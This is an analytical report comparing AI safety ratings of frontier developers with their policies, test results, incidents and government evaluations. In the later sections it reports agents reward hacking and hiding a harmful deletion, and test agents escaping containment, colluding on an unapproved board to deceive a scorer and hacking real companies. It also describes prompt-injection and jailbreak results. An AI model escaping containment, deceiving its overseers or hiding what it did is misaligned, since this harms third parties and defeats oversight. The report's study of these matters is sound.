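Agreement between three ratings would be stronger evidence if the raters had worked separately. In July 2025 the AI Safety Index included SaferAI's full assessment of the companies' frameworks in the evidence for its reviewers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still uses SaferAI's criteria and the evidence it collected, although the institute's reviewers decide the grades.

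The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Its staff added research from companies Stein-Perlman hadn't covered and papers published after he stopped updating the list. SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch for a finding about xAI's Grok 4.

An error can therefore spread from one rating to another. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's framework, it would score the company too low, and the institute's reviewers might repeat the mistake. The overlap is limited, though. Safety frameworks make up a sixth of the AI Safety Index, and published research is one of four indicators in another sixth. If reviewers weighted those four equally, material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would affect about 21% of the total score.

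All three also depend heavily on what the companies publish. If a company exaggerated its safety testing in a system card, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch could both give it too much credit, and their agreement would make the false claim look more reliable.

### Google DeepMind's complaint

Google DeepMind's objection to SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, as Semafor reported, was that they left out some of its safety work.

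SaferAI accepts that a company may do more than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices they think companies should document publicly. A company might fear that detailed promises would expose it to lawsuits, but the researchers see that exposure as part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide. They think a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

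Google DeepMind's complaint is accurate, and it matters for the company's rank. The company came second when Stein-Perlman counted its tests and research, but it still scored only 21%. It also got a C- in the AI Safety Index, which counted that work too. Leaving the work out may explain why SaferAI placed Google DeepMind below Meta, but not why its absolute scores were low.

### SaferAI's work for G42

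SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest with G42, the Emirati company that ranked third of twelve. SaferAI wrote the criteria, helped G42 write its framework and then scored the framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help in footnotes.

One innocent explanation for the high score is that a company advised by people who know the criteria is likely to write a framework that meets them. Help with drafting doesn't make G42's promises weaker. SaferAI also publishes its reasoning and the relevant passage for each of G42's 65 marks, so readers can check whether it was generous, but they still have to trust that it chose the right criteria.

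The conflict of interest doesn't affect the order of the five American companies, because SaferAI scores each framework against fixed criteria. It may affect the 54% that SaferAI says a company would score by copying the best of its peers, because some of the best scores may be for text that SaferAI helped write. A government that wanted to rely on G42's score could ask another group to rescore the framework.

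### The Future of Life Institute's campaigning

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for laws that would restrict the companies it grades. Its press release for the July 2025 edition of its index, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), quotes Max Tegmark as saying that legally binding safety standards are "the only solution". In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. The institute states in its summary of the latest edition that it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

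One indicator brings this campaigning into the grades by recording whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The institute lists that call among its own projects, so companies get credit for agreeing with the institute. The effect is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, going from an F to an A+ on this one would raise a company's overall score by only 0.07 points.

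Lobbying may have mattered more. In July 2025 the reviewers gave significant weight to companies' positions on AI regulation when they graded governance. They acknowledged that xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, had supported SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law. They lowered Meta's governance grade for lobbying against safety rules, and its information-sharing grade because its leaders publicly played down extreme risks.

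These judgements may have put xAI ahead of Meta. xAI was ahead only in governance and information sharing, and it scored zero for risk assessment. Besides politics, its advantages in those two domains included having published its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a chatbot) and having answered the institute's survey. But if the institute had averaged only the other four domains, xAI would have come last, as it did with SaferAI, with 0.81 to Meta's 1.12 and Google DeepMind's 1.64.

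The institute can reply that outside volunteers assign the grades and that it publishes the evidence they use. Lobbying is also part of how a company actually behaves, and it may show how willingly the company would accept outside control, but it is weak evidence of safety competence. A foreign government worried about accidents could set aside the grades based on lobbying and look at the domains closest to technical work.

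### Do companies get credit for paperwork?

OpenAI's rise in July 2025 partly supports this objection. Hardin writes that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind partly because it became more transparent, posted its whistleblowing policy and shared information for the index. OpenAI had published the policy only after news reports revealed that it contained clauses that severely restricted criticism of the company.

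OpenAI overtook a competitor even though its grade for existential safety fell to an F in the same edition. One reviewer wrote that the company had become less focused on safety over the past year and had lost most of its researchers in the area.

The new policy only partly explains OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind, since OpenAI also scored higher on risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. But the largest difference was in governance, where OpenAI was 0.7 points ahead and was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy has some practical value, because employees and outsiders can point to it if the company breaks it.

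SaferAI's score sheets contain an even sharper contrast. In July 2025 xAI scored 57% for stating how much risk it would accept, compared with 24% for Meta, the next highest, and 7% for Anthropic. The draft framework was unusually precise on this point, but the institute found no published tests of xAI's Grok 3 model for dangerous biological, hacking or AI research abilities. Without test results to compare with it, outsiders can make little use of a limit on acceptable risk. xAI later replaced its draft, and in SaferAI's revised scores no company reaches 25% on this part of the assessment.

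The institute itself encouraged companies to improve their paperwork. In 2025 it listed ways they could raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". For four of the seven companies, these included publishing a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Most of its other suggestions, such as more outside testing, would take substantial work. A government that sees a company's grade rise should check which kind of advice the company followed.

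### Too harsh or too kind?

Mistral complains that the AI Safety Index's method penalizes open weights, but it also has a broader objection. It told Axios that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is itself dangerous, and that open models are a check on that power because outsiders can examine them. On this view, the index rewards the companies that keep the most control over AI. The argument matters to a foreign government, which can inspect Mistral's open models much more freely than Claude. But it concerns who should control AI, and doesn't show that Mistral manages its own risks well.

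SaferAI partly concedes that its scores are harsh. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their safety practices, partly by learning from accidents. Anthropic's 34% therefore measures its framework against a demanding standard and isn't equivalent to a mark in a school exam.

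Some of the strongest evidence that the grades are too generous comes from the reviewers who gave them. In July 2025, a reviewer who gave Anthropic the highest risk assessment score of all the companies wrote that she had "very low confidence" that dangerous capabilities were being detected in time. The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C for their safety frameworks, yet concluded that it could not have much confidence in any company to prevent a catastrophe. Stuart Russell said that some companies were making token efforts but none were doing enough.

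A reader who saw only the letter grades could easily miss how worried the reviewers were. Semafor summarized the grades as showing that major companies had done "a poor or only adequate job", but the Future of Life Institute had written that even the leading companies fell short of adequate standards.

A reviewer for the 2026 edition warned that companies may use a good grade to advertise their products as safer than the alternatives, even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If the reviewer is right, a government that preferred the highest-ranked developer would gain little protection from those risks.

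The companies have said little in public about the index. When the December 2025 edition came out, xAI answered a request for comment with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic reply, and the seven other companies did not immediately respond. However, more companies now answer the institute's survey. Three of seven did for the July 2025 edition and five of nine for the latest, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had not answered the earlier one. Tegmark told Axios that this "shows that they care". But companies can earn credit by replying, so their replies don't show that they accept the grades.

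### How Stanford handled appeals

SaferAI's researchers check each other's scores, and the Future of Life Institute surveys companies before its reviewers grade them. Neither organization describes a way for companies to challenge draft scores. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose about their models, does let companies challenge them.

The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten companies on 100 indicators. Meta came first with 54, OpenAI got 48, Anthropic 36 and Amazon 12. The average was 37. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* that the researchers sent every company its draft scores before publication, and all ten replied. Eight, all except Google and AI21 Labs, contested specific scores. On average, they asked for 8.75 more points and got 1.25.

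If those averages cover the eight companies that complained, the companies asked for 70 points in total and got 10. The appeals evidently corrected some mistakes or resolved some doubtful cases, but the companies couldn't simply negotiate a good score. An average gain of 1.25 points would have been too small to close most of the gaps between the leading companies. Stanford had promised to keep the correspondence private, so outsiders can't judge whether it was right to refuse the other 60 points.

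For the second edition, in May 2024, companies submitted reports on themselves. On average, each disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators, and the average score rose to 58. These disclosures would be valuable to a foreign government with few other sources.

The latest edition found is from December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell 18 points to 40 and that progress on transparency had reversed. The researchers had introduced new indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall doesn't measure how much the same companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Stanford's team prepared reports for six others, including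 Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Each report gives the evidence and reasoning behind every point. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic gets a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. It gets none for the instructions it gives people who create training data, because Stanford couldn't tell whether Anthropic still used those it had published in earlier research. It also gets no point for these workers' protections, because it didn't say how much they were paid.

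These examples show why the scores are of limited use in judging safety competence. A company could name its crawler and publish its workers' pay without being any better at controlling a dangerous model. Stanford's procedure would be more useful to a safety rating, especially if companies agreed to publish their objections and the replies.

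## Do the grades match what companies and their models do?

If safety ratings measure more than paperwork, highly rated companies should keep their promises more often, have fewer serious accidents, and build models that behave better in tests. So far only the test results fit the ratings well.

### Promises at the bottom of the table

xAI's record fits its low scores. It released Grok 4 without the expected model card, and it broke its August 2025 safety policy soon after adopting it. The second breach is the better test of the ratings, because all three had scored the company in July. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch had put xAI last of the five companies that all three covered, but the AI Safety Index had not.

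By the summer of 2026, Z.ai and Mistral had still not published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul. The AI Safety Index gives them a D- and an F for safety frameworks, but these grades almost had to match the broken promises, because the reviewers were grading the absence of the same document. The index doesn't cover the other four signatories that Stelling and colleagues found without a framework, so those companies can't be used to test whether bad grades predict broken promises.

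### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic, which has the best grades, gave up a much more important promise. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed levels of capability and the protections each would require. Anthropic presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without those protections, and many readers took this to mean that it would pause if it couldn't make the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains what replaced it.

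The new version divides protections into two groups. Anthropic promises some of them whatever its competitors do. For example, it will keep at least its current safeguards and security for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The rest are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will try to advance but doesn't promise to follow alone. Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation, so the company with the best grades makes no unconditional promise to keep its weights safe from a foreign intelligence service.

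Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Under the old policy, once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold for AI research is much higher and applies to a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

Anthropic's main reason for the changes was that the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic stopped to build protections while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. This is a problem for anyone who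 grades frameworks, because a strict pledge earns a good mark but may also tempt the company to play down what its tests find.

The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors didn't have similar ones. In 2023 this exception covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version widened it to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. SaferAI gave 50% to the pause commitment in a version that came after that change.

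Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they thought that keeping the pledge while relying on the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, even when that was untrue. Openly dropping the pledge seemed better to them. However, they thought a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic believed the danger was serious, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would have much less effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new disclosures.

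Those disclosures could be more useful to a foreign government than the old pledge was. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why Anthropic decided to proceed. No other frontier developer did this in a structured way when Williams and Freund wrote. But Anthropic writes the reports and decides what to leave out. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and has significant redactions.

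The disclosures may partly explain why Anthropic's framework grade in the AI Safety Index rose after it had weakened its pledge. But they don't account for the wider retreat from such pledges, which includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused the companies of moving the goalposts. Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

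These are also the four highest-ranked companies in the index. The overlap is partly because they had promises to weaken. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework, and so no pause commitment to weaken, which means that counting broken promises would make them look more reliable than they are. But the retreat does show that a good grade doesn't guarantee a promise will last. A government that relied on a pause commitment in Anthropic's framework in 2025 would have lost that commitment within a year.

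### Cheating and weak safeguards

Outside tests are a fairer check because a company can't improve its results by rewriting a policy. Two sets of results appeared after the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so they can't have influenced its grades.

The earlier set came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares what it would cost an attacker to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

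FAR.AI (2026) found that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken with few resources. Its proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences other developers already use, which suggests Google and xAI could have done better with existing methods.

The later results come from the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is known as reward hacking. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report doing so.

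InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Z.ai among the developers whose open-weight models did badly. Faisal gives a range for the four open-weight models but no separate figure for Z.ai.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safeguards (FAR.AI, July 2026) | Share of runs with cheating (Gray Swan, December 2026) |
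|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Claude Fable 5 held | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-5.6 Sol held | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Gemini 3.1 Pro failed | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Not in the comparison | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
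| xAI | F (0.65) | Grok 4.5 failed | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ranking the five companies by each one's best reported model gives the same order as the index, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. The rank correlation is 0.9, which a random order would reach only about 4% of the time.

The match is much weaker if companies are ranked by their worst reported model. Google then drops to last, and the correlation falls to 0.6. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a larger gap than the one between Neon and Grok 4.7. Newer models may cheat less, as Claude Opus 5.5 does compared with Opus 5, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon even though Gray Swan dates them only six days apart. A government can't use Google DeepMind's single grade to work out which of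 these models its own agencies or companies should avoid.

Small differences between companies' cheating rates mean little. Faisal reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Google's Neon, at 8.0%, may not be worse. Rates also depend on what the tester counts as cheating and how much of it the tester catches. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute treats its figures as a minimum because the automated monitor it used may miss some cases.

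A different test can also reverse the order. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material that looks harmless, such as a document the agent has to read. According to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time across 15 attempts. Claude models were close behind. Attackers succeeded 64.7% of the time against Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% against one from Nvidia.

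The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (December 2025) described a divide between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on one side and the other companies the institute graded. Google's place in the leading group fits the prompt injection results, but not FAR.AI's results or Google's worst cheating rates.

Good test results may also make a company's models look safer than they are. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has taught them to game the benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of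 interest.

### Models that broke into real companies

The accidents of 2026 match the ratings least. In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when they escaped a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The agents were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

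Hiscott and colleagues report that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into outside companies. Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), covers four cases in which it had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. Stokel-Walker's August article, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, described unauthorised actions online by both companies' agents during a British safety evaluation.

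Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the first four places in the AI Safety Index. They build some of the models most capable of hacking and test them heavily, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. They also admitted to the break-ins, while a developer that ran fewer tests, or monitored them badly, might have nothing to report. The break-ins therefore don't show that high grades go with dangerous companies. Alibaba, which got a D-, also had an incident, in which its ROME agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

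But the accidents count against these companies' safety competence. Anthropic's configuration error was a basic failure to contain a model, and training had failed to make the models stop. A foreign government might have expected a company with a C+ for risk assessment to know whether its test environment had an internet connection.

The low grades overall seem more justified than the ranking of the companies. A government that read the July 2026 edition as a warning about the whole industry would have been less surprised by later events than one that used it to decide which company to trust.

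Another incident concerns how customers use a model. The institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic limits the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Despite the criticism, it received the highest grade of any company for current harms, a B-, which shows that one serious allegation can easily have little effect on an average of nine indicators.

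### Does being graded change a company?

OpenAI's publication of its whistleblowing policy is the clearest case in which a rating may have influenced a company. Hardin presents it as one reason the company rose in the index in July 2025. But news reports had already exposed the policy's restrictive clauses, so OpenAI may have published it because of the press coverage. The index could have given the company another reason to publish, or it could have only recorded a decision that OpenAI would have made anyway.

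After the institute advised four companies to follow OpenAI's example, Anthropic shared more about its own policy, while Z.ai later reported no changes. These responses are only weak evidence of whether the advice had any effect, because it may have influenced Anthropic but not Z.ai, or neither company.

Companies also weakened their safety policies after being graded. xAI weakened the wording of its framework about a month after SaferAI scored it. The four companies that retreated from their pause commitments had all been in the AI Safety Index since 2024. The threat of a lower grade wasn't enough to stop them, though they might have retreated sooner or further if nobody had been grading them.

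Much of the difference is probably due to how much a company has to give up. A company loses little by publishing a whistleblowing policy, but a pause could lose it its place among the leading developers. Anthropic gave this kind of competition as its main reason for version 3.0. Ratings are therefore more likely to produce changes that companies find easy than changes that would slow them down.

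Accidents seem to have had more influence. Cotra notes that after the break-ins, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause would have been a poor guide to its behaviour, because the company dropped the promise and then, only months later, slowed some training anyway. These are again the companies' own reports, and they don't show how much the training slowed.

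Anthropic has since opened itself to more outside scrutiny. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This partly addresses a complaint by the index's reviewers, who had found that almost no company got a truly independent review. Williams and Freund had made a similar complaint about version 3.0. But Anthropic attributes the decision to more powerful models, and it had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Given these other influences, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

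Research on outside evaluations gives some reason to expect little from ratings alone. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record that the company had responded specifically and proportionately, such as by adding a new safeguard that it linked to the finding.

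The study shows that outsiders can rarely confirm a response, not that companies ignored 86% of the findings. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator. A finding about one model also identifies what to fix more precisely than a letter grade does. If even these findings seldom lead to a visible fix, a D+ for existential safety seems unlikely to do so, unless the publicity it attracts matters more to the company than the details.

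A better test would compare companies before and after someone starts grading them. The AI Safety Index allows a rough version of this comparison because it has added companies over time. DeepSeek and Alibaba received poor grades but still had not published safety frameworks by the summer of 2026. By then, seven companies that the index has never graded, including Amazon, G42 and Naver, had published theirs.

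## Do governments use these ratings?

A rating that companies can ignore might still matter if governments used it, and they could give it more or less weight. A minister might mention a grade in a speech. A regulator's staff might cite one as background evidence in a paper about the industry. A procurement office might consider grades in its decisions, for example by asking any supplier with an F for more information. A law could even bar companies below a certain grade from public contracts.

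As of 5 December 2026, a search for references to these ratings in US congressional hearings had found no example of a government weighing one in a decision or giving it legal effect. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search was quick and examples may appear in parliamentary records in London and Brussels, Chinese official papers, procurement rules or diplomatic statements.

The United Nations University, a UN research body, has published the letter grades from the first AI Safety Index, but the university doesn't speak for the UN's member states.

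It is easier to show that governments have influenced the ratings than that they use them. The British government wrote the list of practices that outside researchers used to score six companies in 2023. The Future of Life Institute says the domains it rates echo principles in the EU's Code of Practice and in a G7 reporting scheme for AI developers.

Some of the panelists who grade companies for the index also have influence with governments. Robert Trager regularly advises governments, Yi Zeng serves on a UN advisory body on AI, and David Krueger was a founding research director at Britain's AI Security Institute. An official could easily hear a panelist's opinion of OpenAI without seeing the company's grade.

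### The report written for governments

The ratings could plausibly reach officials through the *International AI Safety Report*, because it grew out of a mandate from world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Malcolm Murray, who worked on SaferAI's ratings, led one of the report's chapters. SaferAI reviewed a draft, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42, which SaferAI has scored. Stuart Russell, another member of the index's panel, was a senior adviser.

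Even if Bengio and colleagues cite a rating in their report, it would be only background evidence. They make no specific policy recommendations, and their report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Among the main developments of 2025, they note that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, but they don't grade the frameworks.

### Laws that use companies' own frameworks

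California and the European Union both rely on safety frameworks, the documents that SaferAI scores, but they use them differently than SaferAI does. SaferAI rates how strong a company's promises are, while California's SB 53 mainly concerns whether the company kept them.

California's SB 53 lists topics that a large developer's framework must cover, such as danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. The developer decides where to set the thresholds. If it breaks its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue for fines. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. The law does not require an independent audit.

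SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a firm promise is easier to break and breaking it can lead to fines. SaferAI gives more credit for "will" than for "may", but a company could weaken its wording to avoid fines and accept a lower SaferAI score.

The rating and the law can also apply to different documents. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, but SaferAI scored Anthropic's older policy. A state lawyer investigating Anthropic would therefore learn little from SaferAI's score of 34%.

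The EU's system gives officials more to examine. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice send the AI Office their frameworks, including parts they withhold from the public. Before releasing one of their most advanced models, they also send a report on its risks and why they consider them acceptable. The Code also requires them to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

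Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for enforcing these rules. These powers let the Commission check some of the claims that the Future of Life Institute has to take on trust.

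Legal deadlines may also influence companies more than grades do. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the changes. The institute still found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

The American rules could change. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that New York had also passed laws on frontier models, but a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53, companies' frameworks could become voluntary again in the state where most leading American developers are based.

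### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Most of these models have public weights, so CAISI can download and run them without asking the developers.

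CAISI published its first major comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models against Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, one of them open-weight, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

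These numbers are much more informative than a letter grade. A government that knew them would have had good reason to discount the slight rise in DeepSeek's grade for current harms in December 2025.

But the tester, CAISI, was not neutral. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which may worry an American official but is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek can prevent accidents.

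CAISI has since tested four more Chinese models, one of them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute:

| Model | Developer's grade, July 2026 | Results published | Abilities | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | F | September 2025 | Behind the best US models, especially in software and hacking | 94% compliance under a common jailbreak |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Not graded | December 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | No results given |
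| DeepSeek V4 Pro | F | May 2026 | About eight months behind the US frontier | No results given |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | D- | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released seven months earlier | Mixed |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Not graded | July 2026 | Well below the best US models at hacking | Did not prevent attempts to develop attacks |

Two of the five sets of results don't cover safeguards. In its tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured the model's abilities, how widely it had been adopted and how heavily it was censored. The model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

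### Checking a developer's own numbers

Governments can test a developer's claims about how well its model performs, which safety raters usually can't. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 Pro model roughly level with American models released two months earlier, but a government test found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. Two of the benchmarks used tasks that weren't public, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly.

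To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^(460 ÷ 200), or about 12.5. On a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

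CAISI's results measure ability rather than safety. A weaker model may be less dangerous even if its developer is careless, so a government needs to know both how capable a model is and how careful its developer is. The results provide some of the information about V4's hacking skills that DeepSeek didn't publish, but they don't show whether DeepSeek ever tested for those skills.

Some of CAISI's later findings were favourable to Chinese companies. V4 cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on security than other Chinese models, and none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it.

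CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful of these studies for judging safeguards. Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten requests to build working attacks on known software flaws that had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

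The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades in the AI Safety Index. CAISI did not include models from xAI or Google, and Google's model did about as badly as the Chinese ones on the index's virology test. A foreign government shouldn't conclude from CAISI's work that American models in general have better safeguards than Chinese ones.

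### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The American and British testers published their results on 23 July, so other governments had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. None of the three main ratings had covered Moonshot.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

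Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result may overstate what the model could do against a well-run company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Chinese officials, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not known to have replied directly to these tests. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that Chinese officials embraced the model as evidence of home-grown innovation, while some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced. That disagreement was about the model's quality, so it doesn't show whether Beijing accepted the findings about its safeguards.

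### The American restrictions of June 2026

The US government has more power over American developers than over Chinese ones, and it began using that power in 2026. According to the consultancy EY, the government announced on 5 May that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI.

The law firm Taft describes the order's terms in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Agencies had to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

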